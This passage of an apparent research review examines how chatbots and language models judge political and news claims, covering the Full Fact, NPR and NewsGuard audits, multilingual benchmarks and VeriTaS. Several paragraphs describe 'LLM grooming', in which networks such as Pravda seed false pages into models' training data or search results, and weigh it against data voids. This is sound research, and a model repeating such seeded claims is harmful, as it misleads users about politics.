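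These averages don't show the large differences in how the models handled old information. In a separate test on 50 athletes who had moved clubs, Gemma 4 accepted the outdated club in 25 cases, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B accepted it in only one. Gemma 4 often relied on outdated knowledge, while Qwen3-8B apparently rejected almost everything. The facts in this study mostly concern sport, company finances and medicines, but the same design would work for politics, where ministers resign, laws change and official figures are updated.

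A drop in accuracy on newer claims, even in a well-controlled test, doesn't show that a model had memorised verdicts, because the model could be missing ordinary facts rather than fact-checks, as with masked names. If accuracy holds steady, the model could be recognising old stories, responding to emotional wording, or answering "false" when most of the claims are false, so a steady score doesn't show that it is verifying new claims.

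Researchers could test whether a model relies on facts or on memorised verdicts by using claims about events before its training cutoff that nobody fact-checked until after it. For a model with a 2025 cutoff, they could use a claim about a 2024 Senate vote that PolitiFact first examined in 2026, provided no other outlet had already rebutted it. The model could have learned how the senators voted, but it couldn't have memorised a verdict. If it judged such claims as accurately as similar ones fact-checked before its cutoff, whether the claims were true or false, that would be good evidence that it was relying on facts.

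## Fresh rumours put to live chatbots

A search-enabled chatbot can read about events after its knowledge cutoff, and it may find a fact-check within hours of publication. Its answer about a rumour that began this week depends less on rebuttals in its training data than on what is online when someone asks. The same chatbot can go from a wrong answer to a right one within days because a journalist has published an article in the meantime.

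### How much live search contributes

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much search helps chatbots answer questions about ordinary news. Each day for 14 days in February 2026, they turned that day's BBC articles in six languages into five-option multiple-choice questions and asked six models to answer them with search switched on. Of the 2,100 questions, Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. On the questions about the US and Canada, switching search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points across the models. They still got 51 to 61% right, probably because many questions concerned new developments in familiar stories. The answer options also helped, since accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower in a one-day test without them.

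Most errors came from the search. In 71.5% of the 1,497 errors, the model had found either nothing useful or a page on the same topic with different details. It had found the right page but misunderstood it in only 3.3% of errors.

Each of these questions was based on a correct article, whereas there may be no online source that contradicts a new rumour. Questions about rumours also tend to contain a false premise. When Suzgun and colleagues introduced a false premise by changing one detail in a question, such as which organisation had published a figure, the accuracy of four models fell from 88–96% to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4), even though "Insufficient information to answer" was one of the options.

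Chatbots often cite fact-checks once they exist. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, reworded to make the original articles harder to find. GPT-4o and GPT-5 still cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of chats, Perplexity in 80% and Alibaba's Qwen Chat in 63%.

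### Full Fact's questions before and after publication

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is well placed to see how a fact-check changes chatbots' answers because it knows when its own will appear. In February 2026 it began asking chatbots about claims just before publishing its articles on them, and again afterwards. Its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and put it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5. They reached the models through each company's API, the connection software developers use, rather than through the public app.

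In August 2026, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after. Several models often made the same mistake, which Full Fact lists only once. Counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication: 23 from Grok, 28 from the three Gemini models and nine from ChatGPT. Full Fact doesn't say how many claims it asked about, so we can't calculate an error rate.

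Many of the errors disappeared after publication, but not all of them:

| False claim | Wrong before the fact-check | Still wrong after it |
|---|---|---|
| A fake picture of a Ryanair plane window is real. | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None |
| A Green Party campaign video in Bengali shows an election victory party. | Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None |
| An AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission is real. | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
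| A video of a 2025 march shows the march of May 2026. | ChatGPT, all three Gemini models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| A fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant is real. | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |

Other outlets may have published rebuttals between the two rounds of questions, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two tries. Full Fact had no comparison group of claims it had not yet published articles on. The best evidence that its articles made a difference is that some corrected answers cited them. Grok cited Full Fact when asked about a fake picture of burning ambulances, and a Gemini model did so when asked about a story that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons.

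A published fact-check may correct a chatbot's answer only on the specific claim it addresses. Full Fact asked Grok whether Keir Starmer had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK. Grok correctly answered that he had not, but falsely added that Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the quotation but denied that Mamdani was mayor of New York. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, four months before Mamdani won the election, so it may have combined the new article with outdated training data.

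The test has limited value for political facts because at least 27 of the 33 errors before publication concerned a picture or video. Knowing about British politics does not help anyone tell whether a photograph of a plane window is genuine. OpenAI also objected that some prompts contained links to social-media posts rather than the image or video files. A model that cannot open a link has to guess, which may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro said a fake picture of a rally in Wigan showed the back of a bus, and ChatGPT said it showed a car boot sale. Only a few errors concerned what a politician or party had said or done. For example, Grok denied that Reform UK had promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales.

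Google complained that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers. Google retested the claims on the Gemini website and reported that Gemini "consistently debunked" them. But it did this after Full Fact had contacted it about the results, when fact-checks were already online, so the retest can't show what answer a user would have got from the website on the day a rumour started.

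### State-backed rumours in July 2026

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested the public versions of six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the 15 false narratives they used, all spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies and first seen between December 2025 and July 2026. The researchers wrote one neutral question about each narrative ("did this happen?") and one that assumed it was true ("why did this happen?"). NewsGuard put the 30 questions to the chatbots, and NPR judged the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks.

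NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened with a correct answer or a challenge to the premise, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It classified answers that met only some of these conditions as muddled. The chatbots debunked the narratives in about three-quarters of their answers, or roughly 135 of 180. All six rejected the premise of the question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", which referred to a historic site that Russia had shelled in June.

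When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI gave a muddled answer that could mislead readers. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

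The AI summaries that search engines place above their links did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. However, the search engines did not all answer the same questions, as Google produced a summary for 27 of the 30 and Bing for fewer than half.

NPR also compared chatbots and AI summaries with ordinary search links, counting only complete failures to challenge the false story. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass, even if most users would never click on it. Even by this lenient standard, search pages failed more often than chatbots, though less often than AI summaries. Google replied that the questions were rare and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links.

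Some of the narratives were more than seven months old when the chatbots were tested, so fact-checkers had had plenty of time to check them. NPR did not publish separate results for old and new narratives. If most of the failures involved narratives from July, the three-quarters figure would overstate how well chatbots handle a rumour in its first week.

### Why 18% and 35% do not make a trend

NPR's result looks much better than the one NewsGuard published a year earlier. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

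These figures also imply that the chatbots debunked 65% of the claims in 2025 and 51% in 2024. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its press release that a broader failure rate, which includes refusals, had fallen from 49% to 35%. Without the refusals, the chatbots were wrong in 26% of their answers in 2024 (18 ÷ 69) and 35% in 2025, a rise of 9 points and much less than a doubling. Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how much more harm a false answer does than a refusal.

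The choice of August 2024 as the starting point matters too. The rate was 30% in the launch audit, according to NewsGuard's *Top AI models collectively repeat misinformation 30% of the time* (2024), and 40% by the end of the year, according to NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). Several cells in this table follow by subtraction from 100%:

| Audit | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked the claim |
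|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

August 2024 had the lowest rate of the six. Comparing August 2025 with December 2024 instead would show an improvement of 5 points. According to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), the rate was still above 28% in January 2026, by which time the audits were quarterly and covered 11 chatbots.

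Each audit uses only ten claims, all new. Ten chatbots answering three prompts about each claim produce 300 answers, but one unusually convincing rumour can affect 30 of them. If the failure rate varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20 ÷ √10, or 6.3 points, for one audit and 8.9 points for the difference between two. The usual margin of error for that difference would then be 17.5 points, slightly more than the reported rise of 17.

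The subject of the claims can matter just as much. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a later NewsGuard audit that tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China claims. In English, the chatbots repeated false information in 15% of answers about the West and 33% of those about Taiwan.

NPR's three-quarters figure can't be added to the series either, because the prompts differed. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, one of the three prompts for each claim in its regular audits comes from a "malign actor" who wants the chatbot to produce misinformation. NPR's experiment had no such prompts, which test honesty more than accuracy.

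NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells testing services to AI companies and licenses the database of false claims from which it draws its test items. It advertises that its testing reduces failures "by two thirds or more", so high failure rates help it sell those services. The findings may still be right, but the company chooses the claims, writes the prompts and grades the answers itself. Licensing the database to developers also creates a risk that models are trained on the claims used to test them. In the joint experiment, NPR graded the answers, which removes part of the problem, but the claims and fact-checks still came from NewsGuard.

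### The model, the search index and the speed of fact-checkers

Let *q* be the share of questions for which a good rebuttal is online when the researcher asks. If a chatbot is right on a share *a* of those questions and a share *b* of the others, its score is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

If *a* is 95% and *b* is 55%, the chatbot scores 91% in a quiet month when *q* is 0.9, but 71% in a month of wars and shootings when *q* is 0.4.

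The share of claims that chatbots debunked rose from 60% in June 2025 to 75% in July, too quickly for better models to be the likely cause. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July had less breaking news, whereas in June events had outpaced the fact-checks. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* also warns that repeating an audit weeks later will give different answers, partly because chatbots begin to cite the new debunks. That is a good reason to test rumours while they are spreading, but it means that the audits partly measure how quickly fact-checkers work.

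A rumour can also reach reputable outlets before anyone refutes it. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) describes NewsGuard's June audit, which covered subjects from the war between Israel and Iran to Moldova's coming elections. The chatbots most often repeated the claim that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au had both run the story, and six of the 11 chatbots repeated it as fact six days after the claim first appeared. NewsGuard refuted it by checking the flight histories and emailing the tracking company. A chatbot limited to published pages could not have emailed the company, and would have reached the wrong answer if it had favoured established newspapers.

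Chatbots tested on the same claims in the same month can find the same fact-checks, so differences in their accuracy must have another cause. These differences can be large. In August 2025, false claims appeared in 57% of answers from Inflection's chatbot and 17% of those from Gemini, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Each company combines its own model with its own search system, and auditing the finished products can't separate the model's errors from the search system's. For example, NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a narrative than in those that succeeded. Either Claude's search ranked those sites too highly or the model gave them too much weight.

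Researchers could separate these causes by asking about each rumour every day from its first appearance, in three conditions: without search, with live search, and with a fact-check pasted into the prompt as soon as one exists. They would also need to save the pages that the chatbot cites. Here are invented results for one chatbot:

| Day | Without search | Live search | Fact-check supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
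| 1, before any fact-check | 50% | 45% | – |
| 3, after the first fact-check | 50% | 70% | 92% |

On day 1, search makes the chatbot slightly worse because it mostly finds the rumour. By day 3, new articles have raised its live score by 25 points. That score is 22 points lower than when the fact-check is supplied, because the search system misses the article or ranks it too low. The last 8 points are lost because the model doesn't accept a correct article it was given. As with PolitiFact's summaries, the results with a fact-check supplied are little evidence of the model's ability to verify claims. Day 1 is much more informative, provided the researchers check that no outlet has rebutted the rumour yet.

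The scoring would have to change for day 1. If nobody has reported reliably on an alleged flight, "there is no confirmation yet" is a better answer than a confident denial. But NewsGuard classifies "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" as a non-response and counts it towards the broader failure rate.

A daily test would also need true claims, to check whether chatbots wrongly reject them. Neither the NPR experiment nor NewsGuard's audits included any. In Full Fact's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact published its article. Surprising reports that later proved correct, such as an unexpected resignation or a leaked policy that a minister then confirmed, would show whether a chatbot can accept a true claim before it is confirmed.

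## Local and non-English political claims

In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, chatbots gave false information in 35% of answers. One of the ten claims tested was that Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The claim came from a fake news report that imitated the Romanian outlet Digi24 and used an AI-generated recording of Grosu's voice. According to Euronews (2025), six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact: Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, Perplexity, Inflection's Pi and Mistral's chatbot. Several linked to the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material.

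If someone had attributed the same insult to the speaker of the US House, many newsrooms would have checked it within a day. Few outlets outside Moldova and Romania follow Grosu, so a search for his name and "sheep" probably returned little besides the fake report and copies of it. Researchers call this a data void, a topic with false pages and few reliable ones. Golebiewski and boyd (2019) described the problem for search engines, and it applies equally to chatbots that search the web. Researchers can find data voids by counting the search pages on which every relevant link repeats a false story, as NPR did.

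A data void can also form around a familiar kind of story. American officials and fact-checkers rejected many stories about dead voters in 2020, so ChatGPT's training data probably contained plenty of rebuttals of such claims. Yet NewsGuard found an answer in which ChatGPT repeated a claim that the BBC had reported thousands of votes by dead people in Moldova's 2024 elections.

### Data voids and deliberate seeding

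NewsGuard blames such errors partly on deliberate manipulation. In March 2025 it reported that chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as accusing the network of "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots. This tactic, known as LLM grooming, involves publishing false material so that it ends up in a model's training data or search results.

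Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested whether data voids explain the errors better than grooming does. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions in English to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok through the public websites. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Three questions were about well-known stories that major outlets had debunked, such as "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" Five came from NewsGuard's report. The other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, including one about 13 alleged Pentagon-run biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

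| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known stories | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| From NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Of the answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support the claim, and ten presented it among "conflicting reports". The other 20 warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network mainly when they find nothing better. They reason that successful grooming should have affected the well-known stories too.

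The pattern fits their explanation, but the evidence is thinner than 416 answers suggest. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, and on three questions it cited the network all eight times. Those are closer to three observations than to 24. In total, five of the 13 questions produced every link. If those five had been a random selection, the chance that none of them would be about a well-known story is

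(8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (13 × 12 × 11) = 0.20.

Links to Pravda sites also don't account for most of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, or 13.5% of its own answers, and never cited a Pravda site. It may have invented those answers or learned them in training. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely to be the main cause, since different chatbots made the same mistakes, but they could not rule it out. Counting links can't detect false material that a model learned in training, which is one of the two things "grooming" refers to.

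The researchers who coined the term defend it in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), but they write only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots. Lawfare attributes some failures to data voids and others to deliberate seeding. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids, which would make both explanations right. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject. A campaign aimed at data voids would instead concentrate on obscure topics.

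In Grosu's case, someone clearly faked the report, and the lack of other coverage (a data void) probably helped it succeed. The disagreement is over whether flooding the web with copies makes chatbots more likely to repeat a false claim. Researchers could compare obscure false claims that have five copies online with others that have 500, keeping the number of reliable pages the same. If chatbots repeated both groups equally often, the data void would be causing most of the harm. NewsGuard's 33% figure can't settle the question because, as Alyukov and colleagues point out, its report gave no full list of prompts and did not separate answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

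### Partisan sites that imitate local newspapers

Data voids also exist in American local politics. Only 937 daily newspapers still operate in the United States, and more than 212 of roughly 3,000 counties have no local news outlet, according to UDN's *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增*, a Taiwanese news report. NewsGuard counts 1,179 partisan websites made to look like local news.

In September 2026, NewsGuard asked seven chatbots about election topics that six left-leaning and six right-leaning partisan news sites had recently covered. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. ChatGPT cited partisan sites in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%, and the other five chatbots fell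 in between. But each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so each chatbot's percentage has a margin of error of about 20 points, and the ranking of the middle five is unreliable.

NewsGuard chose subjects that the sites had covered, so the 48.2% is not the rate for ordinary election questions. It also counts citations, not errors, and a partisan site can report a candidate's vote correctly. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the left-leaning networks published much more often during the period. Some journalists also dispute which sites belong in NewsGuard's category. In TechNewsWorld's *‘Pink Slime’ Sites Outnumber Daily Newspapers on the Web*, Dan Kennedy, a journalism professor, objected in 2024 to the inclusion of States Newsroom, which he thought produced reliable reporting.

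A later example comes closer to a data void. In October 2026, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) found that the Beacon had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. The site belongs to a network of 37 sites whose operators NPR could not identify. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of the answers in the test.

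McCann may really have had the most detailed plan. A fact-checker would have to read every candidate's plan to find out, and few outlets do that for a single House district. Neither test therefore shows how often chatbots get local political facts wrong.

### Accuracy in 30 languages

Saju and colleagues used 61,514 claims to test how well models without web search judge claims from other countries. They took claims up to 2020 from X-Fact, an older multilingual collection, and later ones from ClaimReview records. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help remove claims that lacked enough text to check or depended on a picture or video. They counted misleading and partly false claims as false. The set contains 23,215 claims in English, 8,371 in Portuguese and 118 in Khmer, the smallest group.

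The third column below counts a missing verdict as a failure, and the last two cover only the claims on which a model gave a verdict.

| Model | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | Right on all claims | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.31% | 42% | 72.57% | 80.45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.44% | 58% | 66.05% | 79.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.82% | 57% | 63.33% | 68.55% |
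| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.55% | 41% | about 55% | about 55% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.41% | 34% | – | – |

GPT-3.5's error rate was 49.9% in Serbian, 46% in Arabic and 41.9% in Polish, but 17.1% in German and 12.5% in Dutch. In Saju and colleagues' regression, the odds of a correct answer in Arabic were 0.43 times those in English. If GPT-3.5 judged 75% of comparable English claims correctly, it would judge about 56% of the Arabic ones correctly.

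The amount of text available in a language doesn't explain these differences well. Saju and colleagues used a scale by Joshi and colleagues (2020) that sorts languages into six classes by their digital resources. Arabic and German are in the top class, and Dutch, Polish and Serbian are in the class below.

The claims differ from language to language. One German claim was that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and so must come from a laboratory. This rumour had spread worldwide, and all five models correctly called it false. A Serbian claim that agricultural exports in the first months of 2011 were 40% higher than a year earlier was true, but only Mixtral accepted it. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama called it false, and the other two gave no verdict. A Turkish claim was that the country's economy had grown twice as fast under single-party governments as under coalitions. Fact-checkers rated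 it false, but four models accepted it and GPT-4o gave no verdict. Three examples can't represent 61,514 claims, but they show how a gap between languages could arise because the claims in some languages cover more obscure subjects.

All five models also did worse on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions, which gave the paper its title. GPT-4o was right on 64.8% of the factual claims it judged and 78.8% of the opinions. GPT-3.5 sorted the claims into these types, and it classed the HIV rumour as an opinion even though it asserts a fact. Saju and colleagues checked 50 of its classifications and agreed with 48, so such mistakes may be rare. But the "opinion" group may contain many claims that sound like rumours, which a model can reject by their tone.

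### Why accuracy rose after the cutoff

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o scored higher on claims about events after their training ended than on earlier claims, which greater knowledge of the later events can't explain. In their supplement, Saju and colleagues retested the models on 3,033 claims from August 2024 to February 2025, of which 1,970 concerned specific events after GPT-4o's cutoff. GPT-4o gave a verdict on 917 of these 1,970 claims and was right on 83.5% of the 917, or about 766. If missing verdicts count as failures, the improvement disappears, because GPT-4o was right on only 39% of the 1,970 claims, compared with 42% of all claims in the main test. It probably gave verdicts mainly on the easier new claims.

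The cause doesn't seem to be that new claims rest on old facts. If it were, the models should have been less accurate on claims about new events than on the other claims in the retest. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate on them (83.5% against 81.7%), and GPT-3.5 was about as accurate (74.6% against 75.1%). Further training after the official cutoffs could have helped in the main test, as Saju and colleagues suggest, but the version of GPT-4o they list dates from May 2024, before any claim in the retest.

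The change of source is a more likely cause of the rise. GPT-3.5's cutoff, September 2021, falls soon after the switch from X-Fact to ClaimReview, so comparing its results before and after the cutoff largely means comparing the two collections. GPT-4o's cutoff is two years later, so its "before" group includes nearly three years of ClaimReview claims. It rose 7.9 points, compared with 13.7 for GPT-3.5. The two Llama models have a cutoff of December 2023; one gained 5 points and the other almost nothing.

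The share of false claims may also have risen with the new source. If a model accepts half of true claims and rejects 85% of false ones, an increase in that share from 46% to 85% would explain all of GPT-3.5's rise. Saju and colleagues don't report the share for each period, but GPT-3.5 still did better on later claims in their regression, which adjusts for the verdict. A change in the share of false claims therefore probably explains only part of the rise. Plotting each model's accuracy by year would help identify the cause. If every model improved in 2021, the new source would be responsible, whereas a change at each model's own cutoff would point to its training.

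### CommunityFact's five languages

*CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid et al., 2026) collects 15,992 claims from Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers add to posts on X. A note appears publicly only if raters with differing views find it helpful. GPT-5.5 extracted self-contained claims from posts and notes written in 2025, taking false claims from what the notes refuted and true ones from what they supported. The claims cover politics and finance in English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese. In an audit, the researchers agreed with 90.3% of the labels.

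They tested ten models on the 3,578 most recent claims, in the original languages. These are macro-F1 scores on the political claims for three of the models:

| Model | English | Spanish | French | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-32B, closed-book | 71.8 | 69.4 | 66.0 | 74.9 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, closed-book | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 74.2 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with search | 82.4 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 82.3 | 76.6 |
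| Grok 4.3, closed-book | 54.9 | 51.7 | 52.7 | 58.8 | 53.1 |
| Grok 4.3, with search | 86.1 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 88.5 | 83.0 |

In Singh and colleagues' basic closed-book setting, seven of the ten models did best in Japanese. Better command of Japanese is an unlikely reason, because these models almost certainly learned from much more English than Japanese text. The Japanese claims were probably easier or about better-known subjects. They included only posts whose language matched the note's, so each language has its own claims, and the scores can't separate skill in a language from coverage of the claims' subjects.

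All three search-enabled models gained the most from search in English. Gemini gained 16.7 points on English political claims but only about 8 on French and Japanese ones. This may be because more good pages exist in English or because search systems favour English pages. Each language has only about 500 political claims, so gaps of up to about six points between languages could be due to chance.

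Singh and colleagues then gave the three models the links from the notes as well. Grok's overall score rose by only 2.0 points and GPT-5-nano's by 1.5, while Gemini's didn't improve. But GPT-5-nano gained 5.2 points on Portuguese politics, which suggests its search had been missing useful Portuguese sources.

Suzgun and colleagues' daily test on BBC news had similar results. Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi outlet. The questions differed between languages here too, but each came from a BBC article in the same language as the question, so every question had at least one reliable source in its own language.

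### Separating coverage from language skill

Asking the same questions in two languages is a fairer test of language skill. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the research institute ISD, tested six chatbots in English and Spanish on voting in ten US states. Each state had 15 ordinary questions, such as where and when to vote, and five about past controversies or disputed claims, for a total of 400 answers per chatbot across both languages. Arizona's voting rules are the same in either language, so a difference in accuracy can't come from the facts. It could still come from the search results, because a Spanish question may lead a chatbot to different pages.

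A search prompted by a question about Grosu in Romanian might find a Moldovan rebuttal that an English search would miss. Researchers who want to isolate language skill should therefore turn search off or give the model the same pages in both languages. Even without search, a model may be less able to recall a fact in English if it learned it in Serbian.

To isolate coverage, researchers should do the opposite and keep the language the same while comparing widely covered claims with obscure ones of similar difficulty. Here are invented accuracies for one closed-book model, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each row:

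| Claims | Asked in English | Asked in Serbian |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide rumours and news | 92% | 88% |
| Serbian politics | 62% | 60% |
| Serbian politics, with the relevant figures supplied | 93% | 89% |

The first two rows differ by 30 points in English and 28 in Serbian, which is the effect of coverage. The columns differ by only 2 to 4 points, which is the effect of language. The last row, a check on difficulty, shows that the model judges the Serbian claims as well as the worldwide ones once it has the figures, so it had been missing facts rather than misunderstanding the claims.

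A researcher who compared only worldwide claims in English with claims about Serbian politics in Serbian would find a gap of 32 points and might attribute it to the language, even though the subject also differs. Comparing whole languages in Saju and colleagues' data carries the same risk. Their data probably include the same Covid rumours in several languages, since fact-checkers in many countries dealt with them. Matching those claims across languages would show how much accuracy changes when the subject stays the same.

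## Reliable labels for new claims and the VeriTaS benchmark

Before a researcher can use a claim about Serbian farm exports in a test, someone, usually a fact-checker, has to find out whether it is true and publish the answer. The fact-checker's article gives the researcher a trustworthy label, but it also begins the published coverage rebutting the claim.

It is therefore hard to find claims that are both new and reliably labelled. On the day a rumour appears, no model can have memorised a verdict on it, but the researcher has no verdict either. A year later the label is much more reliable, but a model's correct answer is more likely to come from memory.

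### The seven stages of VeriTaS

One response is to keep replacing the claims. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, describe a benchmark that grows by 1,000 claims each quarter. ClaimReview2025Q4, by comparison, covers a single quarter. VeriTaS has 25,000 claims in 54 languages, which 104 fact-checking organisations examined between 2020 and March 2026, and the team has promised to extend it until at least the end of 2028. It includes everything fact-checkers write about, not only politics. Programs do all the work, in seven stages:

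| Stage | What the programs do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect ClaimReview records from 2016 onwards | 398,000 records |
| 2 | Keep only publishers that belong to the international or European fact-checking network | 335,000 |
| 3 | Download the full fact-checks | 208,000 |
| 4 | Find the post, image or video in which the claim first appeared | 94,000 |
| 5 | Rewrite each claim as a clear, self-contained statement | 72,000 claims |
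| 6 | Convert the fact-checker's verdict into a standard score | 36,000 |
| 7 | Write corrected versions of false or misleading claims | 17,000 corrected claims |

Some of these drops occur only because the team stopped processing records once it had enough.

Stage 6 sets the ground truth. Fact-checkers use ratings as different as "legend" and "three Pinocchios", so four language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and a version of Gemini) read each fact-check and answer up to four questions. Is the image or video genuine? Does it show what the claim implies? Is the text true? Does the claim include the context a reader needs? Each answer is a number from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), with 0 for "not enough information", and a program averages the four models' answers. The claim's overall score is the lowest of the last three answers. Claims above 1/3 count as sound and those below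 −1/3 as unsound.

To check these scores, at least two people fluent in the claim's language judged each of 204 claims. They agreed with the models on whether the claim was sound, unsound or uncertain in 97.5% of cases. The annotators read the fact-check first, so this agreement shows that the models can accurately convert a fact-checker's verdict into scores, but the verdict itself could still be wrong.

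### Higher errors after the cutoff

Models taking the test give a score on the same scale from −1 to +1. Rothermel and colleagues measure mean squared error, the average of

(model's score − correct score)².

When the correct score is +1 or −1, a model that answers 0 has an error of 1, and a model that gives the opposite extreme has an error of 4.

Eight models were tested closed-book on 2,500 claims, 100 from each quarter. Every model's error rose after its knowledge cutoff, on average from about 0.6 to above 0.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. The rise also occurred on claims without images or videos, so the growing share of videos can't explain it. Because the models have different cutoffs, a sudden change in the claims at one date couldn't produce all the rises, although claims that gradually became harder could contribute.

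The next table compares errors across the whole period with errors on 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, after every model's cutoff:

| Model, closed-book | 2020–2026 | Early 2026 | Sound claims, early 2026 | Unsound claims, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.309 | 0.636 | 1.210 | 0.049 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.363 | 0.453 | 0.572 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.520 | 0.701 | 1.179 | 0.240 |
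| GPT-4o | 0.565 | 0.826 | 1.418 | 0.247 |

On the new claims, nearly all of Gemini's error came from sound claims, on which it did worse than a program that always answers 0. Its error on these, 1.210, is what it would get if it confidently rejected 30% of them and scored the rest perfectly. Part of the rise in error after the cutoff may therefore come from a tendency to reject unfamiliar statements, as Qwen3-14B did when names were hidden. Scoring sound and unsound claims separately in the older quarters would help show whether it does.

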